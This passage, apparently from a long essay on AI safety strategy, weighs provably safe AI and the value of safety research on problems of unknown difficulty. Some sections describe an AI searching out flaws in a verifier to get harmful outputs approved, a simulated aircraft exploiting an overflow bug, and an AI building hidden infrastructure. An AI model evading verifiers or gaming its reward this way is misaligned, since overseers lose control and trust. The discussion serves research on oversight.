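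Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesisers, which he takes to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. He estimates, not very seriously, that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. More generally, he thinks guaranteed safe AI only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly which threats exist and what would stop them.

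Omohundro replied that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would need only a proof that it makes nothing else. Nobody, he said, had proposed a machine that works out which DNA is safe. This answers the objection as stated, since comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. But the board must still use ordinary scientific means to judge which sequences are safe. It also has to consider how fragments could be combined, not only whether each one is harmless, since researchers have built an infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA fragments.

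Ammann's main reply is that a world model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature or has complete data about the starting point. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen and possibly more. The dosing model is a sound over-approximation as long as every patient clears between 1% and 3% of the drug each minute.

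Proofs can also avoid simulation altogether. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy never changes:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Here m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The term ½mv² is never negative, so ½kx² can't exceed E, and x is never more than √(2E/k). With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point forever, which can be proved without calculating its path. Another participant in the debate thought it very unlikely that complex minds built from neural networks have such convenient laws. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but argued that one can still prove that they operate within constraints.

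The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still let the system do anything useful. In the dosing example, if a patient clears at least a fraction c of the drug per minute, the highest dose that is provably safe forever is 100 × c units per minute, or 1 unit when c is 1%. To cover patients with failing kidneys, the hospital could lower the assumed c to 0.2%, but the limit would fall to 0.2 units for everyone, and a patient who needs 0.5 would go untreated. If c is zero, no continuous dose is provably safe.

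People can behave in an enormous range of ways. A commenter in the discussion of Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it. If the model allows that a reader might do anything after receiving a message, the AI can pass only by sending no messages. A critic in the same discussion called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". That seems too harsh for engineered settings such as pumps and railways, but nobody in the exchange produced one for a persuasive chatbot.

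The dispute is partly about how much the advocates promise. Dickson accepts formal models as a source of rough estimates, but he thinks the advocates promise failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that the framework allows the specification to contain probabilities of harm. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but Dickson's description better fits Tegmark, who calls in *Provably Safe AI* for harm to be impossible under the laws of physics.

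Dickson also expects that any guarantees will hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough if there is a safe fallback. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. An unverified AI can drive as long as a simple, verified braking system could still stop the car in time. If the verifier checks two steps of a tenth of a second ahead, the car covers 4 metres in that time, so it must be at least 44 metres from any stationary obstacle ahead. The proof doesn't need to cover the rest of the journey. However, the method depends on having something like brakes, and nobody can recall an e-mail that has already persuaded its reader or a weapon design that has been published.

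### The arithmetic of a wrong model

Suppose a proof shows that a system causes harm with a probability of at most one in a billion if its world model is right, and that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the proof gives no protection, so the worst case is certain harm:

Pr(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

The theorem's bound is one in a billion, but the overall evidence only supports a bound of one in a hundred. Halving the chance that the proof's model is wrong would halve this overall bound, while improving the proof to one in a trillion would lower it by less than one in a billion.

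The 1% might come from experience, but it doesn't come from a theorem. A clean record can rarely justify a very low error rate, as with the autonomous car's failure-free miles. Three hundred comparable models without an error support a rate of about 1%, and a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion models.

The true risk may be much lower than 1%, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If at most one wrong model in ten does, the overall bound falls to 0.1%. A runtime monitor that catches nine out of ten dangerous errors in time has the same effect. Monitoring is useful even with a proof, because it can prevent harm in the 1% of cases the theorem doesn't cover. The critic who called over-approximations risible thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. The critic has a point about the word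 "guarantee", which suggests a one-in-a-billion risk to people who haven't done this calculation.

This calculation is no reason to rely on tests instead, because a developer who does so assumes that they resemble real use. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, the same ceiling applies. Ammann points out that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that her approach at least makes them explicit.

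A capable AI could make the problem much worse by looking for the errors. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the outputs a verifier approves would cause harm because of a flaw in the world model. If the AI proposes outputs without regard to the flaw, the risk is 0.1% per output. If it wants to cause harm, can recognise the flaw and considers 10,000 approved outputs, it will find about ten harmful ones on average, and the chance that it finds none is about one in 22,000. Optimisation can have a similar effect without bad intent. In one story from the forum debate, an AI trained to land a simulated aircraft on a carrier learned to crash into the deck at very high speed, because an overflow error in the simulator made this a successful strategy.

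One defence is to give the AI no choice of output. If a problem has exactly one correct answer, and the verifier checks both that the answer is correct and that no other exists, the AI can't choose a harmful answer from several correct ones. This works for multiplication but not for a business plan, which can be written in many acceptable ways. The commenter who asked about human psychology also raised the reasonable question of what fraction of economically valuable work could be verified this way.

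### Machines that differ from the theorem

A proof can also describe a system that differs from the one being run. Hatfield-Dodds gives an example that affects nearly all neural networks. Mathematicians like to reason about real numbers, but computers store floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. He says proofs that ignore this difference are irrelevant to real models.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail to hold on a computer that rounds. Suppose a pump adds 1 to a running total for each unit it delivers and stops at 3,000. With real numbers, the proof that it stops takes one line. But in the common 16-bit floating-point format, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050, and 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so the total stays there and the pump never stops. Engineers can avoid this error by using the computer's rules of arithmetic in the proof, which makes the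 proof longer. The seL4 team closed a similar gap between proof and running program by proving that the kernel's machine code matches its C code.

Physical gaps are harder to close, because the proof must eventually rely on a description of a physical object. A short circuit or a defective transistor can make a chip behave differently from its description. Attackers can also use channels that the description leaves out. Even if a program is proved never to send a password over the network, the sound of the keyboard or small changes in voltage can reveal what the user types.

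Omohundro accepts that proofs about software are enough only if the attacker is confined to the designed digital channels. To guard against physical attacks, he wants devices that detect tampering and then erase the cryptographic keys they need to operate. A proof for such a device would cover a stated class of attackers, for example those who drill into the case or heat the chip. It would not cover an attacker with a method outside that class, and it can't establish whether such a method exists, because that is a question about physics and engineering.

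Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a correct proof describes the machine they received. Comparing every transistor and wire with the design may be impossible, and giving an inspector that much access would create a security risk. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. A secure chip can help by signing a statement of which program it is running, but the user still has to trust the factory that put the key into the chip. That factory is a smaller and more stable thing to trust than a whole AI company. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection to go with them.

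Some attacks target people rather than code. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* acknowledges that code with no technical vulnerabilities won't stop a criminal who talks an employee into handing over a password. It argues that this is no reason to give up on provably safe code, and that embedding hard problems inside solvable ones is counterproductive. That is right as long as people who use the proof remember that it covers only the code.

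### Verified systems and cheaper rivals

Industry has had proof tools for decades but has mostly declined to use them. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that formal methods are uncommon even among engineers who write software for medical devices and aircraft. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, admitted in 1995 that the world didn't suffer much from the kind of problem his research was meant to solve.

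Hatfield-Dodds expects the same for AI. He broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but he rejects it as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He doubts that ordinary code will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies would keep using neural networks for those tasks and someone would still have to deal with the risks. He also thinks people can't keep AI confined to the role of a tool. Anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a few lines of code, by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and having a robot carry that action out.

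Omohundro replies that his approach doesn't require giving up machine learning, because a neural network can work behind a gatekeeper. If the robot has a gatekeeper too, the loop that turns a tool into an agent is less of a worry, but someone building such an agent has little reason to buy a robot with a gatekeeper.

A gatekeeper also makes the agent less useful whenever it refuses something harmless. Suppose it blocks 5% of harmless steps because it can't find a proof in time. If the refusals are independent, a 50-step task finishes without interruption only 8% of the time, since 0.95^50 ≈ 0.08. At one refusal in 1,000 steps, the figure is 95%. A verified agent could compete at the lower refusal rate, but at the higher one its users would soon look for a rival product. As people give AI agents longer tasks, the refusal rate per step has to fall for the agents to stay useful.

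The defenders make two economic arguments. The first is that AI is making proofs cheaper, which Kleppmann predicts will bring formal verification into the mainstream. The second, from Ammann, is that developers can reuse a world model and a specification. If a model of a power grid costs 50 million dollars and twenty successive AI systems use it, the cost per system is 2.5 million dollars.

Both arguments work best for stable settings that people already understand well. Dickson anticipated the point about falling costs. In 2024 he accepted that AI would help find proofs, but saw little evidence that it would help with modelling and specification, which he considers harder. Since then, AI has become much better at proofs, but it has no comparable record of producing reliable world models. Reuse doesn't help much either when an AI assistant moves between law, medicine and gossip within an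 hour, since each would need its own model.

The remaining option is to require proofs by law. Omohundro thought this would be easier if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments can find and regulate. But he conceded that small models were becoming capable enough to cause harm, and that an AI might set up hidden infrastructure. He hopes all AI systems will eventually operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he regards the period before that as the most dangerous.

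The more modest goals don't depend on universal adoption. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, discusses some of them. Omohundro describes his focus as infrastructure that can withstand attacks by AI, with software free of security holes, hardware that doesn't leak signals and cryptography that resists mathematical attack. Verified software makes a hospital safer even if no other hospital has it, so the hospital has a reason to buy it without a law or treaty. Some sceptics of guaranteed safe AI also consider this work worth doing. A commenter on the post objected that it doesn't address many of the original fears, including biological weapons designed with AI.

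### Safe parts and an unsafe society

Suppose every AI system in use has a correct proof of the right property, and no rival undercuts it. Großmann argues that society could still be unsafe because alignment "does not compose". He means that a group of aligned systems may not be aligned, and that even an aligned group can do harm when it interacts with people and institutions.

Two pumps can each be proved to deliver at most 10 millilitres an hour. If a nurse connects both to the same tube, the patient can get up to 20 millilitres an hour, even though both proofs are correct.

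Feedback can also skew decisions even when each one follows the rule. Großmann cites research on predictive policing, in which software sends officers to wherever the records show the most crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records show 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each day, a single patrol goes to the district with more recorded offences and records one more there. After 100 days, the records show 111 offences in the first district and 10 in the second. Every entry is accurate, but the first district has had all the policing.

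The evidence on groups of AI systems is thinner. Großmann reports one study of agents built from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions did worse on ethical criteria. In another study, agents that tended to conform could drive a population towards the opposite of its members' default positions. He acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start. The studies therefore don't test his claim directly.

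The claim is correct in general, since a property of the parts doesn't automatically carry over to the whole. But some properties do carry over if designers plan for it. If the hospital allows at most two pumps per tube and limits each to 5 millilitres an hour, the total provably stays within 10 millilitres an hour. Software engineers routinely rely on such limits between components, as they did on the Little Bird helicopter. Designers need a limit on how the parts can interact and someone with the authority to enforce it.

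A society has few such limits. Großmann gives the example of public bodies that rely on the effort of writing a comment or filing an application to limit how many they receive. If thousands of people each ask an AI for one honest, well-argued objection, no single request breaks any sensible specification, but together the objections may overwhelm a planning office. No proof about the AI would prevent this, and a developer who tried to include the planning office in the world model would soon have to include every other institution.

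Großmann concludes that waiting for a solution to alignment risks delaying other measures, and that money should go now into making institutions more resilient. His argument shows that resilience is needed, but not that guarantees about individual systems are worth less, because many of the measures he recommends depend on them. For example, the planning office could accept only one objection per resident, but that rule is useless if AI agents invent residents.

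## Does greater difficulty make safety research more or less valuable?

Großmann is pessimistic about solving alignment and concludes that money should go into institutions. Others are just as pessimistic but argue that work on a safety problem matters more if the problem is very hard, because the world will probably fail to solve it and disaster may follow. The usual reply is that each hour of work on a very hard problem achieves little, so people should work on something else. To judge between these arguments, we have to estimate how much the chance of success changes with extra work.

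### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who choose between causes often ask how important a problem is, how tractable it is and how neglected it is. With suitable definitions, these three factors multiply to the marginal value of work on the problem, which is the expected benefit of one more unit of effort:

- Importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in effort
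- Neglectedness = percentage increase in effort / extra unit of effort

When the three factors are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra unit of effort. Suppose the world has spent $50 million on a problem, solving 1% of it is worth $10 million, and a 1% increase in spending solves another 0.2% of it. An extra $1 million is a 2% increase, so it solves 0.4% of the problem and is worth 10 × 0.2 × 2 = $4 million.

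The formula is true by definition, so we can't use it to predict anything until we assume how the factors change as effort grows. The simplest assumption is that importance and tractability stay the same. Each doubling of effort then does equal good, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. This is a form of diminishing returns, an idea Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University presents in *Prospecting for gold* (2016), a talk on doing as much good as possible.

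The probability of disaster isn't one of the three factors. Importance measures how much better the world would be with the problem solved, which can be the same whether the world will probably solve it or probably fail to. A high risk of failure therefore makes a problem worth working on only if the work lowers that risk.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes two common mistakes in using the formula. The first is forgetting that it applies to marginal effort. It can guide a single researcher, but if a whole research community used it to abandon every well-staffed problem, those problems would soon be neglected. The second is dismissing a problem just because others already work on it, instead of considering the product of all three factors.

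### When the difficulty could be almost anything

Giving a laptop to every child would be hard, but we could estimate the cost fairly well. For an economical fusion reactor or a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, we don't even know the order of magnitude of the resources required. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which began a series by Cotton-Barratt in 2014, offers a simple model for such cases.

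In the model, a problem has a difficulty D, measured in units of effort. Total effort below D achieves nothing, and total effort of D solves the problem completely. Nobody knows D, but it lies somewhere between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, and every doubling of effort within that range has the same chance of reaching it. (Statisticians call such a distribution log-uniform.) The chance that a total effort z is enough is then the share of the range that z covers on a logarithmic scale:

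Pr(solved by z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose other people will spend z0 anyway, and extra work raises the total to z1. The gain is the difference between the chances at z1 and z0. Since log(z1/x) − log(z0/x) = log(z1/z0), it simplifies to:

Gain = log(z1/z0) / log(y/x)

For example, a safety problem might take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and the world might put in 10,000 before it needs the solution. The range spans four factors of ten, each with a 25% chance of containing the required effort, D. An effort of 10,000 covers two of them, so the chance of success is 50%. Another 1,000 researcher-years, or 10% more effort, increases that chance by about 1.0 percentage point (log(1.1)/log(10,000)).

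If the problem is ten times harder, so that it takes between 1,000 and 10,000,000 researcher-years, the chance of success without extra work falls from 50% to 25%, but an extra 1,000 researcher-years still adds 1.0 percentage point. The extra work makes a difference only if D is between 10,000 and 11,000, and moving the range doesn't change the probability of that as long as the range still includes both numbers. In this model, neither a likely disaster nor slow progress changes the value of the extra work.

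The calculation changes if the world has already spent the 10,000 researcher-years and failed, because we then know that D is larger and all the probability lies in the rest of the range. That range spans two factors of ten for the original problem and three for the harder one, so 10% more effort has a 2.1% chance of solving the original problem and a 1.4% chance of solving the harder one. The extra effort is therefore less likely to succeed on the harder problem, though by less than a factor of two.

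The model also assumes that a solution exists. If that is uncertain, we can multiply the gain by the chance that one exists, so a 20% chance reduces a gain of 1.0 point to 0.2. This matters for proofs of safety because some safe networks may have no short proof. Failure is also evidence that no solution exists. If we start with a 50% chance that the problem is solvable, and effort then covers half the range without success, the chance falls to one third.

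### How much difficulty can matter

Cotton-Barratt next considered the case where a solution keeps providing benefits once found. Research today then gives some chance of having those benefits a year earlier. He estimates the value of an extra dollar as kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the total spent so far and k depends on the difficulty. B, z and k correspond to importance, neglectedness and tractability respectively. He hadn't set out to reproduce this three-factor model, which the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had been using informally, and he took the match as some evidence that the model is robust.

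He breaks tractability down further:

k = θ × p / ln(y/z)

Here p is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches y, z is spending so far, and θ corrects for whether success is plausible at all near current spending. The logarithm greatly reduces the effect of difficulty. If y is a million times z instead of ten times, 1/ln(y/z) falls only by a factor of six. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects this part of tractability to change the answer by no more than about a factor of ten. Spending on two problems, by comparison, can easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

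His example is nuclear fusion. If annual spending is $5 billion, success would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, then a version of the formula that uses annual spending gives a value of about $22 for each extra dollar. If the same chance required a ten-thousandfold increase, each extra dollar would still be worth about $11. These inputs are rough guesses, but the estimate depends much less on the difficulty than on the benefit or the spending.

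Tractability can still be close to zero if either p or θ is tiny. A perpetual motion machine is almost certainly impossible, so its p is tiny. Travel to other stars may be possible, but nobody will achieve it with slightly more effort than today's, so its θ is tiny. The model's flat distribution makes θ all or nothing, because the gain drops to zero as soon as effort falls outside the range.

A bell curve replaces this sudden drop with a gradual decline. Cotton-Barratt left that case open, but the calculation is simple. Suppose the logarithm of D (to base 10) follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. There is then about a two-thirds chance that D lies within a factor of ten of its median. This is what 10% more effort achieves:

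| Median difficulty, compared with planned effort | Chance of success without help | Gain from 10% more effort |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 98% | 0.2 points |
| One tenth | 84% | 1.0 points |
| Equal | 50% | 1.7 points |
| 10 times | 16% | 1.0 points |
| 100 times | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.02 points |

Extra safety research is most valuable when the effort people will make anyway is about enough to solve the problem. If the problem is easier, it would probably be solved without extra work, so greater difficulty makes extra work more valuable. If it is harder, extra work probably won't be enough, so greater difficulty makes extra work less valuable. People who disagree about whether a hard problem deserves more effort may therefore just disagree about whether the effort already expected will be enough to solve it.

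AI coding provides a small-scale comparison. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) measured how much extra computing power helped AI models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs to fix. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.78) and collapsed on the hardest tasks. But the models' estimates of difficulty from the bug reports alone had almost no correlation with the benefit. Research problems are much larger than bug fixes, but the result is a reason not to give up on a problem just because it looks hard from its description.

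### The trouble with a single estimate

Using a single best guess of a problem's difficulty instead of the whole distribution can exaggerate the value of extra research. Suppose someone thinks that a problem will take 10,500 researcher-years and that the world will spend 10,000. An extra 1,000 would then seem to turn certain failure into certain success, making it worth as much as the solution itself. With a distribution ranging from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, the same work raises the chance of success by only 1.0 percentage point, so the best guess exaggerates its value about a hundredfold.

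In the log-uniform model, the gain is inversely proportional to the width of the range on a logarithmic scale. Increasing effort by 10% adds 4.1 percentage points if the range covers one factor of ten, 1.0 if it covers four, and 0.5 if it covers eight. Railway planners usually know the cost within a factor of two or three. Mathematicians who tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem had no such estimate, and the proof took more than three centuries.

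A focused push on alignment research probably won't decide whether the world solves alignment, but it may still be worth making. If a solution would prevent a catastrophe that kills a billion people, raising the chance of a solution by one percentage point would save ten million lives in expectation. Few people would claim that their own work will be decisive, but it is easy to make a milder form of the same mistake by arguing that the world isn't on track and that one focused push would be enough.

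Greater uncertainty about difficulty lowers the gain only for problems that seem roughly within reach. If we double the standard deviation of the bell curve to 2, the gain at the peak falls from 1.7 points to 0.8. But for a problem whose median difficulty is a hundred times the planned effort, the gain rises from 0.2 points to 0.5, because the problem is now more likely to be much easier than it looks. Doubting our difficulty estimates therefore weakens the case for favoring problems that seem nearly solved over those that seem far too hard.

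Multiplying average importance by average tractability is also an error when the two depend on each other. Suppose a box contains one of two puzzles, with equal probability. One pays $1,000, but you have only a 0.1% chance of solving it in an hour. The other pays $1, and you have a 99% chance. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about 50%, so multiplying them values an hour's work at about $250. But the expected payoffs of the two puzzles are $1 and $0.99, so the hour is worth only about $1. The first estimate is too high because the large prize never comes with the high chance.

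Safety research can have the same structure. Suppose a researcher thinks two possibilities are equally likely. Either alignment is easy, and her work would make 10% of the necessary progress but companies would finish the job without her, or it is so hard that disaster is certain and her work would make no progress. Her work does no good in either case. It looks valuable if she multiplies the averages, because on average she makes 5% of the progress and the risk of disaster is 50%. To avoid this error, she has to multiply importance by tractability within each scenario before taking the average.

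### Partial solutions

The analysis so far has counted only a complete solution, but most research fields contain many separate problems, and people tend to solve the easy and valuable ones first. Cotton-Barratt argues that, as a first approximation, the total benefit from such a field will grow with the logarithm of the effort. For example, the total number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed the same law for scientific discoveries in 1978.

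The logarithmic approximation is less accurate for very young and very old fields. One study that Cotton-Barratt cites counted first-rate contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. Under the square-root pattern, each doubling of effort increases results by about 41%, so returns diminish more slowly. This could favour early investment in AI safety, although a count of first-rate contributors is a weak measure of progress. The logarithmic rule has still influenced funders. *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* quotes Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, as treating returns to its grants as logarithmic by default.

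Partial results greatly strengthen the case for working on very hard problems. For the problem in the table whose median difficulty is 100 times the planned effort, suppose each tenfold increase in effort also produces partial results worth 5% of a full solution. Then 10% more effort adds partial results worth about 0.2% of a full solution, which doubles the value of the work. Research on provable safety has this advantage, because verified containment software is useful even if nobody proves that a language model is honest. By contrast, an incomplete proof may be worth very little, even if only one of its 100 steps is missing.

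In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies a model without a threshold, in which an AI company divides its computing power between stronger models, safety research and customers during 18 months of rapid progress. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe in every remaining month. In one scenario, moving some computing power from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. In a milder scenario, the same shift cuts it from 25% to 14%. The reduction is 24 percentage points when the danger is high and 11 when it is low, which supports the view that greater danger is a reason to do more safety research. Gan stresses that these probabilities come from judgements about a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

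However, this effect has a limit too. In both scenarios, the research roughly halves the total hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks. If the total hazard is H, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^−H, so halving H replaces this chance with its square root. A 25% chance becomes 50%, a gain of 25 points, but a 1% chance becomes 10%, a gain of 9, and a 0.01% chance becomes 1%, a gain of about 1. If research halved the hazard at every level of danger, it would be most valuable when the probability of catastrophe without it was 75%, and less valuable above that.

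### Deadlines

Difficulty matters much less if the world can wait for a solution. Suppose a field spends 1,000 researcher-years every year, and somebody adds another 1,000 today. The field then takes four years instead of five to solve a problem that needs 5,000 researcher-years, and 49 years instead of 50 to solve one that needs 50,000. In each case the world gets the benefits a year sooner. The added research is less valuable for the harder problem only if later benefits count for less.

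A deadline changes this. Suppose a dangerous AI system will arrive in ten years, a solution is useless after that, and the field can do 10,000 researcher-years of work before then. The extra 1,000 researcher-years matter only if the problem needs between 10,000 and 11,000. The field would solve a problem needing 5,000 in time without them, and would still fail to solve one needing 50,000. If nobody knows when the deadline is, the total effort available is uncertain as well as the difficulty, which again spreads the value of extra work over a wider range of problems.

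In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends choosing work partly by its urgency. He treats a discovery as making information available earlier. That could be worth a great deal in AI safety, but it isn't worth much for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which future people or machines will probably be better at answering. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the last chapter, Bostrom also prefers problems that are "elastic to our efforts", meaning they give a lot of output for each unit of input. This is close to tractability in the three-factor formula. By these standards he favours strategic analysis and building a community of capable supporters, and he lists technical safety research among other options that might be cost-effective.

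The guide contrasts his view with Andrew Ng's, who was then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. Ng compared preventing evil AI to preventing overpopulation on Mars, which could be a serious problem in hundreds of years but which he didn't yet know how to work on productively. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, Ng thought θ was close to zero. A participant in the reading group replied that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to notice, whereas nobody may notice when safety research becomes productive, and by then it may be too late. Ng's argument also depended heavily on his guess that the danger was centuries away.

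### AI researchers and the case for waiting

AI systems may soon add far more research effort than people can. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. It mentions tentative extrapolations that they would automate months-long projects by mid-2028. They still fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do.

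Suppose AI raises the total effort before the deadline from 10,000 to 100,000 researcher-years. An extra 1,000 years of human work then adds 1% to the total instead of 10%, which makes it much less valuable. Under the same bell curve, take a moderate problem with a median difficulty of 10,000 and a hard one with a median of 1,000,000. Without AI researchers, the extra human work adds 1.7 percentage points to the chance of solving the moderate problem and 0.2 to the chance of solving the hard one. With them, it adds about 0.1 points to either, because the total effort is now well above the moderate problem's median difficulty and closer to the hard one's.

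This makes a strong case for waiting. If the money that pays for 1,000 researcher-years today could buy the equivalent of 10,000 in AI work a few years from now, a funder who waited would add 10% to the total effort instead of 1%, and the gain on the hard problem would be 1.0 point instead of 0.1. But the calculation assumes that AI work is as useful as human work and arrives before the deadline.

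Automated safety research may be useful for only some parts of the problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that retrain other models to correct known faults. Each attempt takes about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and is scored on a fixed test, so an agent can try hundreds of ideas. Runs in which people suggested research directions did no better. According to the paper, however, some failures have no test because they are new or looked too minor in weaker models to justify one.

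Work that AI can't do would limit the overall speed-up. Suppose a problem needs 8,000 researcher-years of experiments and 2,000 of human judgement about what to test and what the results mean. If AI cuts the experiments to 80 researcher-years, a hundredfold reduction, the total is still 2,080. That is less than a fivefold reduction overall, and nearly all the remaining work is judgement. People who can improve that judgement now would be doing the work that AI is least likely to speed up.

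Research done by AI could also convince people they have succeeded when they haven't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI agents don't try to sabotage it. Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned, so researchers would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it shows. Human research has the same weakness, but AI could produce far more research than people can examine carefully. The models above assume that people will recognise a solution when they have one. This assumption is safer for formal proofs, which a simple program can check against their specification.

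Gan also argues against waiting, because safety knowledge lowers the risk only after researchers have it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 4% a month for 18 months, and a discovery cuts it to 2%. A discovery after three months removes 2 points of risk in each of the remaining 15 months, or 30 points of total hazard, while one after 15 months removes only 6. Gan finds that a company should generally use more of its safety computing early, relative to what customers get, unless safety research quickly becomes more productive. People who recommend waiting expect that it will, so the disagreement is largely about how fast AI will improve safety research and how much of the danger will come before then.

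### What failure reveals

In the log-uniform model, failure shows only that the problem needs more work than has been done so far. Real researchers try particular approaches, and when one fails, they may not know whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) works out what a rational researcher would do in this situation. At any time, the researcher can use resources to come up with a new approach, which may be sound or flawed. Only a sound approach can succeed, and with enough work it will, but this takes longer if the problem is hard.

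If the researcher knows the difficulty, the best plan is simple. She works on one approach for a fixed time, drops it if it hasn't succeeded, and never returns. If she doesn't know the difficulty, she should sometimes go back. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a sound approach has a 90% chance of success if the problem is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. This is how two failures would change her beliefs:

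| | At the start | After a year on approach A fails | After a year on approach B also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Chance that A is sound | 50% | 33% | 38% |
| Chance that another year on A succeeds | 25% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Chance that a year on a new approach succeeds | 25% | 20% | 15% |

Suppose a researcher has tried approach A and then approach B, and both have failed so far. B's failure suggests that the problem is hard, which would explain more of A's failure and so makes it more likely that A is sound. Another year on A still looks slightly less promising than it did before B failed, but the prospects of a new approach have fallen much further. Developing a new approach also takes resources, so returning to A can eventually become the better choice. In one of Wu's examples, the researcher works on the first approach until time 1.06,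 on the second until 2.12, and on both until 2.25, when she starts a third.

This gives research managers a reason to keep records of abandoned approaches and the skills to resume them. Neural network verification may be an example. The bounds that work for some image classifiers are often too loose for transformers, which might mean that the method is wrong or that transformers are hard to verify by any method. If other methods also fail, the original one is worth reconsidering. Funders may also have to encourage new approaches. Wu finds that an entrepreneur who receives a share of the value of success will spend too long on each approach and try fewer than would be best overall.

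Whether a researcher should ever stop looking for new approaches depends on what "hard" means. Wu shows that if hard problems are merely slow to solve, the researcher should never stop for good. After enough work without success, she becomes confident that all her current approaches are flawed. Flawed approaches would have failed on an easy problem too, so her estimate of the difficulty moves back towards its starting point, and a new approach becomes worth trying again. If hard problems are impossible, a long run of failures makes it increasingly likely that this is one of them, and there is a maximum number of approaches she should try. A researcher who can't find a proof of safety for a large network doesn't know whether finding one is slow or impossible.

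## How should effort be divided when nobody knows how hard the problem is?

A researcher who can't tell whether a problem is slow or impossible still has to decide what to work on, and so does an AI company. One approach is to list the possibilities and ask what would help in each. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) does this with three scenarios:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely enough to align advanced AI. Researchers should then worry more about misuse, lost jobs and shifts of power between countries.
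- In the intermediate scenario, AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Researchers should find safe ways to train powerful systems and persuade other developers to use them.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Researchers should collect evidence of this and warn the world.

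The existing methods are mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. In the second, an AI does much of the rating by following written principles. Anthropic also describes a near-pessimistic case, in which the world might halt AI progress while it works on safety.

Anthropic wanted to prepare for every level of difficulty, but it expected its research to matter most if the problem was of intermediate difficulty. Gradual improvements to Constitutional AI would achieve a lot at the easier end of that middle range, while mechanistic interpretability was Anthropic's most promising approach at the harder end.

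Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, drew the same uncertainty as a probability distribution. His scale of difficulty runs from trivial to impossible, passing through building a steam engine, the Apollo Moon programme and settling whether P equals NP (whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly). Optimists put most of their probability near the steam engine, and pessimists near the impossible end. An Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that views within the company averaged out to a roughly uniform distribution, because there was almost no evidence for any part of the scale. The researcher called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying".

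### Where existing methods would stop working

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, uses AI techniques in place of Olah's comparisons. Each level describes what would be sufficient to align AI powerful enough to transform society.

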